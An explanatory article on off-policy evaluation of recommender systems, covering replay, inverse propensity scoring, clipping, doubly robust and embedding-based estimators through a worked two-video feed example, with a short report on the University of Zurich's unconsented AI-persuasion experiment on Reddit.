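# Off-policy evaluation: can logged user interactions replace new human trials?

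## What does it mean to test a policy on old logs instead of on new people?

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) is a set of statistical methods for estimating how well a new decision-making system would perform, using records from an older system. The methods suit systems that repeatedly make the same kind of choice and observe a response each time, such as a website that picks its top story or a music service that picks a playlist. Recommender systems, which decide what items each user sees, are a leading application, along with digital advertising and medicine. In a live test, a company would show the new system to some of its users and watch what they do. With OPE, the company tries to estimate from the old records what people would have done, without exposing anyone to the new system.

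Testing on old logs is attractive when the new system might harm test participants. A system that chooses messages to persuade, or videos to hold attention, may manipulate its users, and measuring that manipulation would ordinarily require subjecting people to it. Whether old logs can be used to measure it instead depends on what they contain and how much the new system differs from the old one.

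### What a log records

In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe a general service for contextual decisions that they built at Microsoft Research. In each interaction, the system receives a context, which is whatever it knows at that moment about the user and the situation. It chooses an available action and then observes a reward, a number that stands for the response. On a news site, the context is the reader's location and browsing history, the action is the article at the top of the page, and the reward is whether the reader clicks. For a technical-support assistant, the context is the conversation so far, the action is a pointer to a possible solution, and the reward drops when the customer asks for a human.

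A log that is fit for OPE also includes the propensity, the probability with which the system chose the logged action. These systems make some of their choices at random, so each choice has a probability to record. Under a simple scheme called epsilon-greedy, the system picks uniformly among all available actions with a small probability ε and otherwise follows its default. Agarwal and colleagues store each interaction as a tuple (x, a, r, p), for context, action, reward and propensity.

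*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public dataset of about 26 million records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site. Over seven days in November 2019, the site ran two systems side by side. One chose items uniformly at random, and the other favoured items with a better record of clicks while still trying the rest. Each record contains features of the user such as age, gender and past clicks (hashed to hide the original values), the item, the probability that the system would display it in that position, and whether the user clicked. In the campaign that covered all items, users clicked on only 0.35% of the random system's displays and 0.50% of the other system's.

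Logs are harder to use than labelled images because they record the reward only for the action the system took. In image recognition, one correct label is enough to mark every possible guess as right or wrong. Narita, Yasui and Yata (2021) add in *Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* that logs over-represent the actions the old system favoured, so a plain average over the log reflects the old system's choices.

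Recording errors are also common. According to the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the reward usually reaches the log later than the decision and by a different route, and engineers may lose it or join it to the wrong decision. Agarwal and colleagues report that editors at the MSN news site sometimes locked a story in place, overriding the algorithm. In such cases, typical systems record only the override. In large advertising systems, auctions, filters and business rules intervene between the ranking model and the screen, so propensities are typically neither logged nor well defined, according to *Beyond IPS* (2026) by Malmir, Radwan and colleagues at Meta. Even an accurately recorded reward shows only what someone did. Castells and Jannach note in *Recommender Systems* (2023) that a past purchase does not necessarily mean the customer liked the item.

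### Policies and their value

A policy is a rule that gives, for each context, the probability of showing each available item or message. The usual notation is π(a|x), the probability of action a in context x. The logging policy is the one that was running when the system recorded the data, and the target policy is the new one whose performance someone wants to estimate. The value of a policy is the average reward it would earn if it were in use. Liang and Vlassis (2022), in *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems*, write it in the standard form:

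V(π) = E[ r(x, a) ], with x drawn from the population of contexts and a drawn from π(a|x).

Here r(x, a) is the average reward that action a earns in context x, and E denotes an average. The formula averages r over the actions in each context, weighting each action by the probability π(a|x) that the policy chooses it, and then averages the results over all contexts. The policy affects the value only through these probabilities. The contexts and the rewards r(x, a) depend on the users, and OPE assumes that they stay the same when the new policy replaces the old one.

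Suppose a feed shows each visitor one of two videos: A, which is plain, or B, which is sensational. On every visit, the feed chooses at random, showing A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, whoever the visitor is. (An epsilon-greedy scheme with A as its default and ε = 0.4 would do this, since the random branch gives each video a probability of 0.2 and the default adds 0.6 to A.) After 1,000 visits, the log looks as follows.

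| | Propensity | Times shown | Clicks | Clicks per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A (plain) | 0.8 | 800 | 72 | 0.09 |
| Video B (sensational) | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Message C (new) | 0 | 0 | none recorded | unknown |

Because the feed ignores the context, the estimated value of the logging policy is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.112, which matches the 112 clicks in 1,000 visits. The company now wants to know how many clicks a policy that shows B more often would get, and what would happen if it introduced C, a message the feed has never shown.

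### Why people look for a substitute for live trials

The direct way to answer either question is an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to one of two systems. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) calls these experiments the gold standard for online platforms, but notoriously expensive. Most updates to a working system are small improvements, and behaviour such as clicking or watching is noisy, so a test must run for a long time or use a large share of the traffic to detect the difference. According to *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017), a test should also span regular cycles such as the weekly one. These requirements limit how many tests a platform can run at a time.

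A single log can be used to evaluate many candidate policies, including ones that nobody had thought of when the system recorded it. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the data needed for A/B testing grows in proportion to the number of policies, while the data needed from a randomised log grows with the logarithm of that number. They estimate that evaluating a billion policies from a log takes about as much data as 21 A/B tests. This works only if the system gave every relevant action some minimum probability when it recorded the log. If that probability is zero, they note, one cannot correctly evaluate arbitrary policies.

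A poor system also annoys the users it is tested on, and some of them may leave. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) write in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that online experiments can be costly and unethical, and can reduce the welfare of individuals.

An experiment on Reddit shows how badly a live trial of persuasion can go. Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-generated comments to try to change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments over roughly four months, and the researchers counted the marks that members award to commenters who change their view. The researchers had not asked members for consent. The accounts' personas included a rape victim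 and a trauma counsellor, according to the forum's moderators in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university at first defended the project and called the risks minimal, though it gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It later told 404 Media, for *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the results would not be published.

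The moderators compared the Zurich team's study with OpenAI's, which had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were. They objected that the Zurich team was "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data". The ethical difference is real, but a downloaded copy records how members responded to one another and contains no responses to what a new model would write.

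OPE avoids exposing a new group of people, but others were already exposed when the log was collected. Somebody saw every item in it, and where the system chose at random, the log itself came from an experiment. *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2022) relies on randomised news recommendations. The researchers judged harm to users unlikely because the system chose only among articles that human editors had already selected. The 200 visitors who saw the sensational video B had no such protection.

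### How a log differs from a trial, and when it can answer for one

In a trial such as an A/B test, the platform deploys both the old and new policies, each to some of its users, and compares the average outcomes. Any effect the new policy has on people during the test can show up in the results, including effects its designers did not foresee. Logs record how people responded to the old policy, so using them to evaluate a new one means answering a counterfactual question, which Liang and Vlassis phrase as "what would have happened had we deployed a different policy?"

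The same formulas apply to both designs if, as Jeunen does, we treat an A/B test as a log whose logging policy acts as the first system with probability p and as the second otherwise. But the new policy produces some of the records in an A/B test and none in an ordinary log, so an ordinary log provides evidence about the new policy only where the old policy happened to do the same thing.

Logged data can also become outdated. Agarwal and colleagues saw breaking news shift the interests of many MSN readers at once, and they caution that an estimate predicts future performance only while the environment stays stable. Trial results become outdated too, but a trial at least measures the new policy at a time when someone intends to use it.

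Writers on OPE assemble their assumptions in different ways. Malmir and colleagues ask for known propensities, for a logging policy that covers what the target policy would do, and for no unobserved changes between the system's choice and the outcome. Douglas and colleagues assume that contexts keep arriving from the same distribution and that the reward depends only on the action taken in that context. Put plainly, and with a further condition about the reward itself, a log can answer for a trial under four conditions:

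1. The logging policy sometimes did what the target policy would do in the same context.
2. The evaluator knows the propensities, and no hidden factor drove both the system's choice and the user's response.
3. The users who arrive, and the way they respond to a given action, do not depend on which policy is running.
4. The logged reward is the outcome that the evaluator cares about.

If a target policy raises B's share of the feed from 20% to 60% of visits, the first two conditions hold, because the log contains both actions the policy would take and the feed chose between them at random with fixed odds. The third is doubtful. Visitors who see B three times as often may tire of it or grow to like it. Either would be a preference shift, meaning a change in what users want or respond to that the policy itself causes. When a page has one recommendation slot and users do not affect one another,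 Douglas and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that each response depends only on the item shown. They warn that this assumption may fail in feeds with several slots or on social platforms. Whether the fourth condition holds depends on what the company wants to learn. The log records the right outcome for forecasting clicks, but 40 clicks in 200 showings do not measure whether sensational videos are bad for the people who watch them.

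Message C fails the first condition because the feed never showed it to anyone. Replay runs the target policy over the log and keeps only the events where the policy's choice matches the logged one, which leaves no events for C. Importance weighting multiplies each logged reward by the target policy's probability of the action divided by the logging policy's probability, but there are no logged rewards for C to multiply.

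## How does replay score a policy on a log?

The feed never showed message C, but it showed videos A and B, so its log contains evidence about policies that mix the two differently. Replay is the simplest way to use that evidence. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), a paper about choosing stories for Yahoo's front page, sketched the method. Li, Chu and colleagues then analysed it in detail in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010). The usual practice had been to test new policies on a simulator, a model that predicts how users would respond. Li and colleagues objected that any such model introduces its own errors, whereas replay uses only real users' responses.

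The procedure goes through the log one event at a time:

1. Start with an empty history and a total reward of zero.
2. Take the next event and give the target policy its context, without the logged action or reward.
3. Let the target policy choose an action.
4. If the choice matches the logged action, add the logged reward to the total and add the event to the history, which the policy may consult in later choices.
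5. If the choice differs, discard the event, since the log holds no response to that choice, and leave the policy exactly as it was.
6. At the end of the log, divide the total reward by the number of events kept.

### Why a uniform log gives an unbiased estimate

Suppose the logging policy chose uniformly at random among K actions. The logged action then matches the target policy's choice with probability 1/K, regardless of who the visitor is, which action the target policy picks or how the visitor would have responded. The matching events, which replay keeps, are therefore a fair sample of those the target policy would have produced in live use.

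For an event with context x, the probability that the logged action is a and replay keeps the event is π(a|x) × 1/K. Summed over all actions, this is 1/K, the same for every context. Among the kept events with context x, the share with action a is therefore π(a|x), which is how often the target policy would choose a.

If the feed had shown A and B 500 times each, a target policy that shows A on 40% of visits and B on 60% would match about 200 showings of A and 300 of B. At the log's click rates of 0.09 for A and 0.20 for B, those showings would bring 18 and 60 clicks. Replay would score the policy at 78/500 = 0.156, which equals its value of 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.20.

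Replay uses only a small part of the log. Li and colleagues show that keeping T events takes K × T logged events on average, where K is the number of items to choose from. Their Yahoo log held about 40 million visits from ten days in November 2009, with about 20 articles available at any moment, so replaying one policy would use roughly 2 million visits. For a fixed policy with value g and a log of L events, the estimate's error is on the order of √(Kg/L). A site with twice as many items therefore needs a log twice as long for the same precision.

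Uniform logs are also hard to get. Li and colleagues acknowledge that concerns about user satisfaction may rule out uniform randomisation in risk-sensitive applications. One source is an old A/B test that split users evenly. *An Opportunistic Bandit Approach for User Interface Experimentation* (2020) used replay on A/B-test data from online retail.

### What happens when the log is not uniform

The feed's actual log contains 800 showings of A and 200 of B. The same target policy matches 320 showings of A and 120 of B, which together get about 53 clicks. Replay therefore estimates the policy's value as 53/440, or 0.12, but the value is still 0.156 if users respond as before.

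The error arises because A makes up 73% of the kept events, although the target policy would show it on only 40% of visits. Replay keeps an event with action a in proportion to π(a|x) multiplied by its propensity, so the sample is still skewed toward the actions the old policy showed most often. Ten times as many visits would produce 0.12 again. The old policy earned 0.112, so the company would expect to gain 0.008 clicks per visit by showing the sensational video more often, but the real gain would be 0.044.

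*Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008), a forerunner of replay, uses a simple correction. For each action, it divides the matched rewards by the number of times the log shows that action, then adds the results. Here that gives 28.8/800 + 24/200 = 0.156. The correction is valid only if the old system ignored the context when it chose. If the feed had always shown A by day and B by night, and the target policy did the reverse, the log would contain many showings of both videos but no matches. Langford and colleagues prove that in such a case two worlds can produce identical logs even though the new policy earns nothing in one and the maximum in the other.

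When the propensities are known and above zero, rejection sampling corrects replay even if the old system used context. The evaluator keeps each event with a probability proportional to its importance weight, π(a|x)/p, scaled so that no probability exceeds 1. The weights in the example are 0.5 for A and 3 for B, so the evaluator keeps one in six showings of A and every showing of B. That leaves about 133 showings of A and 200 of B, which matches the new policy's 40:60 split and gives an estimate of 0.156. The method discards two-thirds of the log because it scales every probability by the largest weight, which belongs to the action the old policy showed least often relative to the new one. Inverse propensity scoring avoids this loss by reweighting events instead of discarding them.

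### Testing a policy that learns

Many recommenders keep learning while they run. These learners, often called bandit algorithms, balance showing what has worked so far against trying options they know little about, and each response changes their later choices. Replay can test a learner because it supplies responses one at a time, and only for actions the learner chose. Li and colleagues prove that if the logged actions were chosen uniformly at random, every possible history of contexts, actions and rewards is exactly as likely under replay as in live use.

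Even so, a single run can give a misleading estimate. Li and colleagues describe a learner that commits permanently to one of two actions, depending on a coin flip in its first visitor's context. One action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The learner's expected reward is 0.5 per visit, but every run averages either 0 or 1, however long the log. Averaging over many runs solves this in principle.

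They also checked how much ordinary learners vary, using more than 4 million visits from a single day in May 2009. They ran three algorithms 100 times each on random halves of the data:

- Epsilon-greedy, with the article that has the best record so far as its default.
- UCB, which favours articles whose click rate could still turn out to be high given the data so far.
- LinUCB, a version of UCB that also uses the reader's features.

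The standard deviation of the estimated click rate was about 2.4% of the mean for epsilon-greedy and below 1.5% for the other two. All the runs used the same day's visits, so these figures don't include day-to-day variation.

The proof assumes that visits are independent, but real visits are not quite independent. A live policy may show a returning reader its top article several times, while readers in the random log usually see a changing mix. Li and colleagues thought people probably click less on an article the more often they see it, so they counted consecutive views of one article by the same person as a single visit. With this adjustment, the replay estimates came close to live click rates at Yahoo. The adjustment makes the two rates comparable, but it leaves out any change in a reader's response between one showing and the next.

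### The time acceleration problem

Replay gives a learner fewer visits to learn from than live use would. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (Nicol, Mary and Preux, 2014) examines the effects. If T visits arrive while K articles are on the page, a live learner gets T responses, but under replay it gets about T/K. This only makes the estimate noisier for a fixed policy, but a learner that improves with practice will look worse than it is, because replay stops while it is still learning.

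A longer log would solve the problem if stories and readers stayed the same, but in news the extra data would come from a later period, with other stories and perhaps readers with other tastes. According to Nicol and colleagues, a story stays active for between a few hours and two days, and its click rate falls over that time. They describe replay as equivalent to running the algorithm "with time going K times faster than in reality".

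Time acceleration can reverse the ranking of two learners. In an example with 10 articles and 20,000 visits, Nicol and colleagues compare UCB, which learns quickly but ignores information about the reader, with LinUCB, which learns slowly but has a better model. Replay covers only about the first 2,000 steps, so it underestimates a learner that needs more time to perform well. A method much like UCB won a competition that used replay on a public Yahoo log, and they think time acceleration is the most likely reason it won.

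Their remedy, Bootstrapped Replay on Expanded Data (BRED), uses the bootstrap, a statistical technique that imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the one at hand. From a log of T events, they draw K × T events at random with replacement and replay the learner on this expanded log, so about T events survive. They repeat this many times and average the results, and the spread between runs indicates how uncertain the estimate is. Because each original event appears about K times in an expanded log, a learner might overfit to particular visitors. To prevent this, they add a little random noise to the contexts, a step they call jittering.

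Nicol and colleagues first tested BRED on artificial data, where they could compute the true click rate. The data had 10 articles, four with broad appeal and six that interested only some readers. BRED's error in estimating LinUCB's click rate fell much faster than replay's as the log grew. Jittering made a big difference for small logs, less for large ones, and none for UCB, which does not use the context.

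They then used the public Yahoo log, cut into about 630 portions within which the set of stories did not change. They had no live traffic, so their reference value for each portion was the average of 100 replays of UCB on the full portion, shuffled differently each time. They gave BRED and replay only 1/K of the events. BRED came closer to the reference value, and replay tended to underestimate UCB on small portions. Because the reference was itself a replay estimate, the experiment shows that BRED can approximate what replay would give with K times as much data, but not how well either method predicts live results.

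BRED's resampling adds no new people. If a fixed policy always makes the same choice in the same context, its matches in the expanded log are mostly copies of those in the original, and Nicol and colleagues say the method does not work for such policies. BRED also needs periods in which conditions stay constant. The estimate does not reflect real changes if the periods are too long, and it becomes noisy if they are too short. The proofs cover fixed randomised policies, but there is no general guarantee for algorithms that are still learning, which BRED was meant to evaluate.

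### What has extended or replaced replay

*Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2012) had already introduced an evaluator that wastes less of the log. Replay uses the kept events both to feed the learner and to measure its reward. This evaluator uses rejection sampling only to feed the learner, and measures the reward from every event by combining importance weights with a model that predicts rewards. It can also keep more events than strict rejection sampling allows, in exchange for a small bias.

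On logged search results from a large website, rejection sampling kept about 900 of every 20,000 events, and their method kept about 13,000. In a separate test on news documents, they evaluated a policy that learned over 300 steps. The typical error was 0.018 with rejection sampling. With their method, it was 0.009 at a cautious setting and 0.095 at the loosest setting they tried. A small bias in an early step can affect every later step, because the learner then learns from a history it would not otherwise have had.

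Other work extends replay to systems where each action changes the next situation, as in a game. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016) developed three such evaluators in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and tested them on data that included records from an educational game. One of them, per-state rejection sampling, groups logged events by starting state and stops when it reaches a state with no unused events. Tang, Frujeri and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning* that almost every observation in a realistic system is unique, so such a simulation ends after a few steps.

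Tang and colleagues trained a neural network to group similar observations, so each group has more events to draw on. In a small grid-navigation task, the simulation tracked a real learner for a median of 16 training rounds. Cruder versions ran for 50 rounds, but their errors were more than five times as large. The task had 25 positions and no human users, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work with people.

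Replay has also influenced live testing. *Design Experiments to Compare Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2026) proposes a design called Artificial Replay, which compares two learners without running two separate full-length trials.

For fixed policies, importance weighting has largely replaced replay. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls it the more versatile approach because it works with any log whose propensities are known and above zero for every action. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) uses weighted estimators to value policies and reserves replay for measuring how fast a learner improves under different definitions of the reward, which the value of a fixed policy cannot show.

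## How does inverse propensity scoring correct for what the old system chose to show?

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) keeps the feed's entire log, including the two-thirds that rejection sampling discarded, and reweights the records to correct the imbalance. Survey statisticians have used the idea since at least 1952. If one in four young people answers a questionnaire and one in two older people does, a pollster can count each young respondent as four people and each older one as two. IPS likewise divides each logged reward by its propensity to make up for how rarely the old system chose that action. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) uses a similar survey to explain policy evaluation.

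### Why the reweighted average is right on average

The IPS estimate multiplies each logged reward by its importance weight, w = π(a|x)/p, and averages over all n records:

V̂_IPS = (1/n) Σ wᵢ rᵢ

For the policy that shows A on 40% of visits and B on 60%, the weights are 0.5 and 3, as in rejection sampling. Each of the 72 clicks on A counts as half a click, and each of the 40 clicks on B counts as three:

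(72 × 0.5 + 40 × 3) / 1,000 = 0.156

This matches the policy's value if users respond as before. The proof that it does so in general, on average, is short. In context x, the logging policy chooses action a with probability π₀(a|x), and that action earns r(x, a) on average. The expected weighted reward of one record is therefore

Σₐ π₀(a|x) × [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × r(x, a) = Σₐ π(a|x) × r(x, a).

Inverse propensity scoring multiplies each logged reward by the target policy's probability of choosing the logged action, divided by the logging policy's probability of choosing it. In the expected value of this weighted reward, the logging policy's probabilities cancel, leaving the reward the target policy would earn on average in that context. Averaging over contexts gives V(π), the target policy's overall expected reward. The mean of n weighted records has the same expectation.

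The cancellation works only if π₀(a|x) is above zero wherever π(a|x) is. An action the old system never chose has no records, so IPS in effect gives it a reward of zero. The logged p must also be the probability the system actually used, and r(x, a) must be the same under both policies. The proof otherwise needs no theory of what users like or why they click, which is the main attraction of IPS.

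### What the weights cost in precision

An estimator that is right on average can still be far off on any one log. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, give the variance of IPS as the sum of three terms, divided by n:

- The randomness of individual rewards, multiplied by the squared weights.
- The variation in the policy's value from one context to another.
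- The variation in w × r(x, a) among the actions the old system might have chosen in the same context.

Two of the three grow with the weights. For the feed, all three together give a standard error of about 0.019, compared with about 0.011 if the company had run the new policy live for 1,000 visits.

A common summary of this loss is the effective sample size, which compares the weighted log with a log of equally weighted records:

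n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The feed's weights add up to 800 × 0.5 + 200 × 3 = 1,000, and their squares add up to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9 = 2,000. The effective sample size is 1,000²/2,000 = 500, half the visits. This is only a rough guide because the formula ignores the rewards. Here it is somewhat too high, because the large weights fall on B, whose clicks vary more. About 370 live visits would give the same standard error as the log.

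The loss can be much worse. Suppose the old feed had shown B on only 1% of visits, so 1,000 visits included ten showings of B and perhaps two clicks on it. The weight for B would be 60, and the effective sample size would be about 28. One more click on B would raise the estimate by 0.06, nearly the whole difference between the new policy's click rate of 0.156 and this old feed's 0.091. IPS would still be unbiased, but its estimate would be too noisy to base a decision on.

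### Clipping the weights

The simplest remedy is to replace every weight above some cap c with c:

V̂_clip = (1/n) Σ min(wᵢ, c) rᵢ

With a cap of 2, each click on B counts twice instead of three times, and the estimate becomes (36 + 80)/1,000 = 0.116. The standard error falls from 0.019 to 0.013, but the old policy averaged 0.112, so the clipped estimate misses almost all of the gain.

When rewards cannot be negative, clipping can only lower the estimate, and it does so for actions the new policy chooses more often than the old one did. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) point out in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* that the bias is small only if those actions have low rewards. But a company usually builds a new policy because it expects those actions to have higher rewards. If the logged outcome were a harm, such as complaints, clipping would understate the harm from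 the actions the new policy uses more often.

Gilotte and colleagues at Criteo, an online advertising company, checked whether any cap on the weights would work in practice. They took an A/B test that the company had run in production and computed the weights for estimating the new system's performance from the old system's log. To detect an improvement of 1%, they needed both the variance and the bias to be smaller than that. The variance was acceptable only with a cap below about 10², but the upper bound on the bias was acceptable only with a cap above 10²³.

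Weights can be this large because each action in their system is a whole ranked list of products, and the old system may have had almost no chance of producing a list that the new one prefers. The 10²³ figure comes from a worst-case bound, which assumes that every clipped display would have earned the maximum reward. The real bias at a cap of 100 may have been far smaller. But a company can't compute a valid confidence interval without knowing that bias, so Gilotte and colleagues concluded that no cap would let them determine whether the new system was better.

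### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Self-normalised IPS divides by the total weight instead of the number of records:

V̂_SN = Σ wᵢ rᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weights average 1 in expectation, but in any one log their average may be higher or lower. If by chance the feed had shown B 220 times and A 780 times, with the same click rates, the weights would add up to 1,050. Plain IPS would give 0.167, because the log contains too much of B, the more heavily weighted video. Self-normalising divides by 1,050 instead of 1,000 and gives 0.159, which is closer to the true 0.156. It also keeps the estimate within the range of the observed rewards, so the estimated click rate can't exceed 100%, whereas with plain IPS it can.

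Self-normalising adds a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With a lot of data, the total weight is close to n, and Gilotte and colleagues note that the self-normalised and ordinary estimates are then nearly the same, so self-normalising hardly reduces the variance. If only one record in the log matches what the new policy would do, the self-normalised estimate is that record's reward.

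Clipping can be combined with dividing by the sum of the weights. With the cap of 2, the feed's clipped weights add up to 800, and dividing by 800 gives 116/800 = 0.145. This recovers much of what clipping lost, because the division treats the missing weight as if it had the same average reward as the rest. That assumption fails when the clipped records come from people who differ from the others. Gilotte and colleagues mention that some shops have a small group of customers who spend several times more than everyone else, and a new system may change what that group sees without changing much for other customers. They therefore built estimators that make the correction separately within contexts, and compared the results with live tests.

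### Predicting the rewards instead

The direct method avoids weights. It fits a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the reward of each action in each context, then averages the predictions over the actions the target policy would take:

V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a)

The direct method, which uses a model to predict rewards, usually has much lower variance than IPS because it doesn't multiply any reward by a large number. But it isn't guaranteed to be right on average, since any error in the model carries over into the estimate. If the model predicts a click rate of 0.15 for B instead of 0.20, the direct method gives 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.126, and a longer log does not help if the model has the wrong form. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) explain in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that the model is learned without reference to the target policy, so it may fit best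 where the old system had most of its data and worst on the actions the new policy would choose.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses importance weights only to correct the model's errors:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

With the faulty model, the first part is 0.126. The model predicts 30 clicks for the 200 showings of B, but the log contains 40, which is 10 more, so the second part adds 3 × 10/1,000 = 0.030. The total is again 0.156.

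The name refers to what happens when one of the two ingredients is wrong. Suppose the log also misreports B's propensity as 0.25 instead of 0.20, and A's as 0.75 instead of 0.80. The feed's true value is 0.156, and the estimates would be as follows.

| | IPS | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and propensities both right | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Model wrong about B | 0.156 | 0.126 | 0.156 |
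| Propensities wrong | 0.134 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Both wrong | 0.134 | 0.126 | 0.150 |

Dudík and colleagues (2011) prove that the bias of the doubly robust estimator is the average of the model's error multiplied by the relative error in the propensity. In the last row, the model's error on B is 0.05 and the relative error in the propensity is 0.2, which multiply to 0.01. The target policy shows B on 60% of visits, so the total error is 0.006. The proof assumes that the model is fitted on different data from the records used for the evaluation.

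"Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning" compares three estimators on nine public classification datasets. It turns each dataset into a log by picking one label at random for every example and revealing only whether that label was correct. Because the full answers were available, each policy's true score could be computed and compared with the estimates. Inverse propensity scoring and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, since the probability of each logged choice was known exactly, and the doubly robust estimator had lower variance. The direct method, which predicted outcomes with a simple linear model, had a much larger bias.

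The improvement depends on how predictable the rewards are. A perfect model for the feed would only lower the standard error from 0.0188 to about 0.0174, because nearly all the noise comes from individual visitors clicking or not, and a model of average click rates can't remove that noise. Gilotte and colleagues make the same point about display advertising, where a typical click rate is around one in a thousand. The model predicts 0.001 and the outcome is 0 or 1, so subtracting the prediction changes almost nothing and the doubly robust estimate is close to IPS.

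### Why large catalogues make the weights explode

IPS is easier with two videos than with a large catalogue. If the old system picks uniformly at random among K items and the target policy always picks one particular item in each context, about one record in K gets a weight of K and the rest get zero. With 5,000 items, a million records would leave about 200 with nonzero weight. In Saito and Joachims's simulations, the variance and mean squared error of IPS grew more than 300-fold between 10 items and 5,000 at a fixed sample size. Doubly robust estimation helped somewhat but did not remove the problem. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) describes how reward models also fail as the catalogue grows, because the log rarely or never shows many items in some contexts and the model has to extrapolate.

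Without further structure, no estimator can improve on the worst-case error of IPS by more than a constant factor. Doing better with a large catalogue therefore requires assuming something about what the items have in common.

Saito and Joachims assume that a description of each item, which they call an embedding, captures what matters about it. An embedding can be as simple as a product category. Their estimator, marginalised IPS (MIPS), replaces the item's probability with the probability of its description e:

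w(x, e) = p(e | x, π) / p(e | x, π₀)

Suppose a system chooses uniformly among 1,000 films in ten genres of 100 films each, and a target policy always recommends one particular comedy. The ordinary weight for that film is 1,000. The weight for the comedy genre is 1/0.1 = 10, and the evaluator can use every record in which the system showed any comedy.

This estimate is unbiased if the logging policy had some chance of choosing every description the target policy might choose, and if an item affects the reward only through its description. Saito and Joachims call the second condition "no direct effect". In the example, this means viewers in the same context respond equally well to every comedy. The condition is hard to verify. If it fails, the bias depends on how much the reward differs among items with the same description, how poorly the description identifies the item, and how differently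 the two policies choose among items that share a description.

A more detailed description of the items reduces the bias but makes the weights large again. A description that identifies every item exactly gives ordinary IPS. Saito and Joachims therefore recommend sometimes leaving out features that have little effect on the reward, accepting some bias to reduce the total error.

Whether the estimate can detect manipulation depends on how the evaluator describes the messages. If one message about a product is factual and another plays on the reader's fears, but the evaluator groups messages by product category, the estimator will assign both the same response.

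Someone also has to supply the descriptions of the actions. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) proposes learning them from the log. It trains a model to predict rewards and uses the model's intermediate outputs as the descriptions. In its experiments, these did better than descriptions defined in advance, on both synthetic and real data.

A newer kind of recommender writes out each recommendation as a semantic ID, a short sequence of codes in which each code narrows the choice further. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Semantic ID Recommenders*, Betlei (2026) asks whether groups of items that share their first few codes can serve as the item descriptions. The question arose from logs at Criteo, where the system explored at random but strongly favoured high-scoring items. The effective sample size for individual items was only about 0.3% of the number of records.

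The right answers for those logs are unknown, so Betlei measured accuracy on KuaiRand, a public dataset with a portion in which items appeared uniformly at random. It covers 7,339 items, and the target policy's true value was 0.499. On simulated logs of 5,000 records, plain IPS on individual items had a typical error of 1.57, too large to be useful for a rate that must lie between 0 and 1. Self-normalising reduced the error to 0.155, and grouping items by code as well reduced it to 0.087.

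The built-in codes were no more accurate than ordinary clusters of similar items, but they make a group's probability easier to compute. The system generates the codes one at a time, so multiplying the probabilities of the first few gives the exact probability of the group. Other groupings require the probability of every item, which such a system usually does not provide.

The improvement is also smaller than it may look. Companies mostly want to know which of several candidates to test, so Betlei ranked 16 simulated variants and compared the ranking with the true one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, grouping raised the score from 0.08 to 0.13 with 1,000 records and from 0.15 to 0.18 with 5,000. When the variants differed only in how they chose within groups, estimates for individual items ranked them at least as well as grouped estimates did.

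### Ranked lists

Many systems show several items at once, and the reward often depends on the whole page, such as how long a searcher takes to find a useful result. The action is the entire list, called a slate. There are 1,860,480 ways to choose and order five of 20 items. Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) observe in *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* that a new policy will usually pick lists that do not appear in the log unless it is very similar to the old one.

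Their solution is to assume that the reward for a page is the sum of a contribution from each slot. Each contribution may depend on the context, the item and its position, but not on the other items on the page. The log doesn't need to record the contributions separately. In the simplest case, where the old system filled each of ℓ slots independently, the weight for a logged page is

w₁ + w₂ + … + w_ℓ − ℓ + 1,

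where w₁ is the ordinary importance weight for the item in slot 1, and so on. IPS would multiply these weights instead of adding them.

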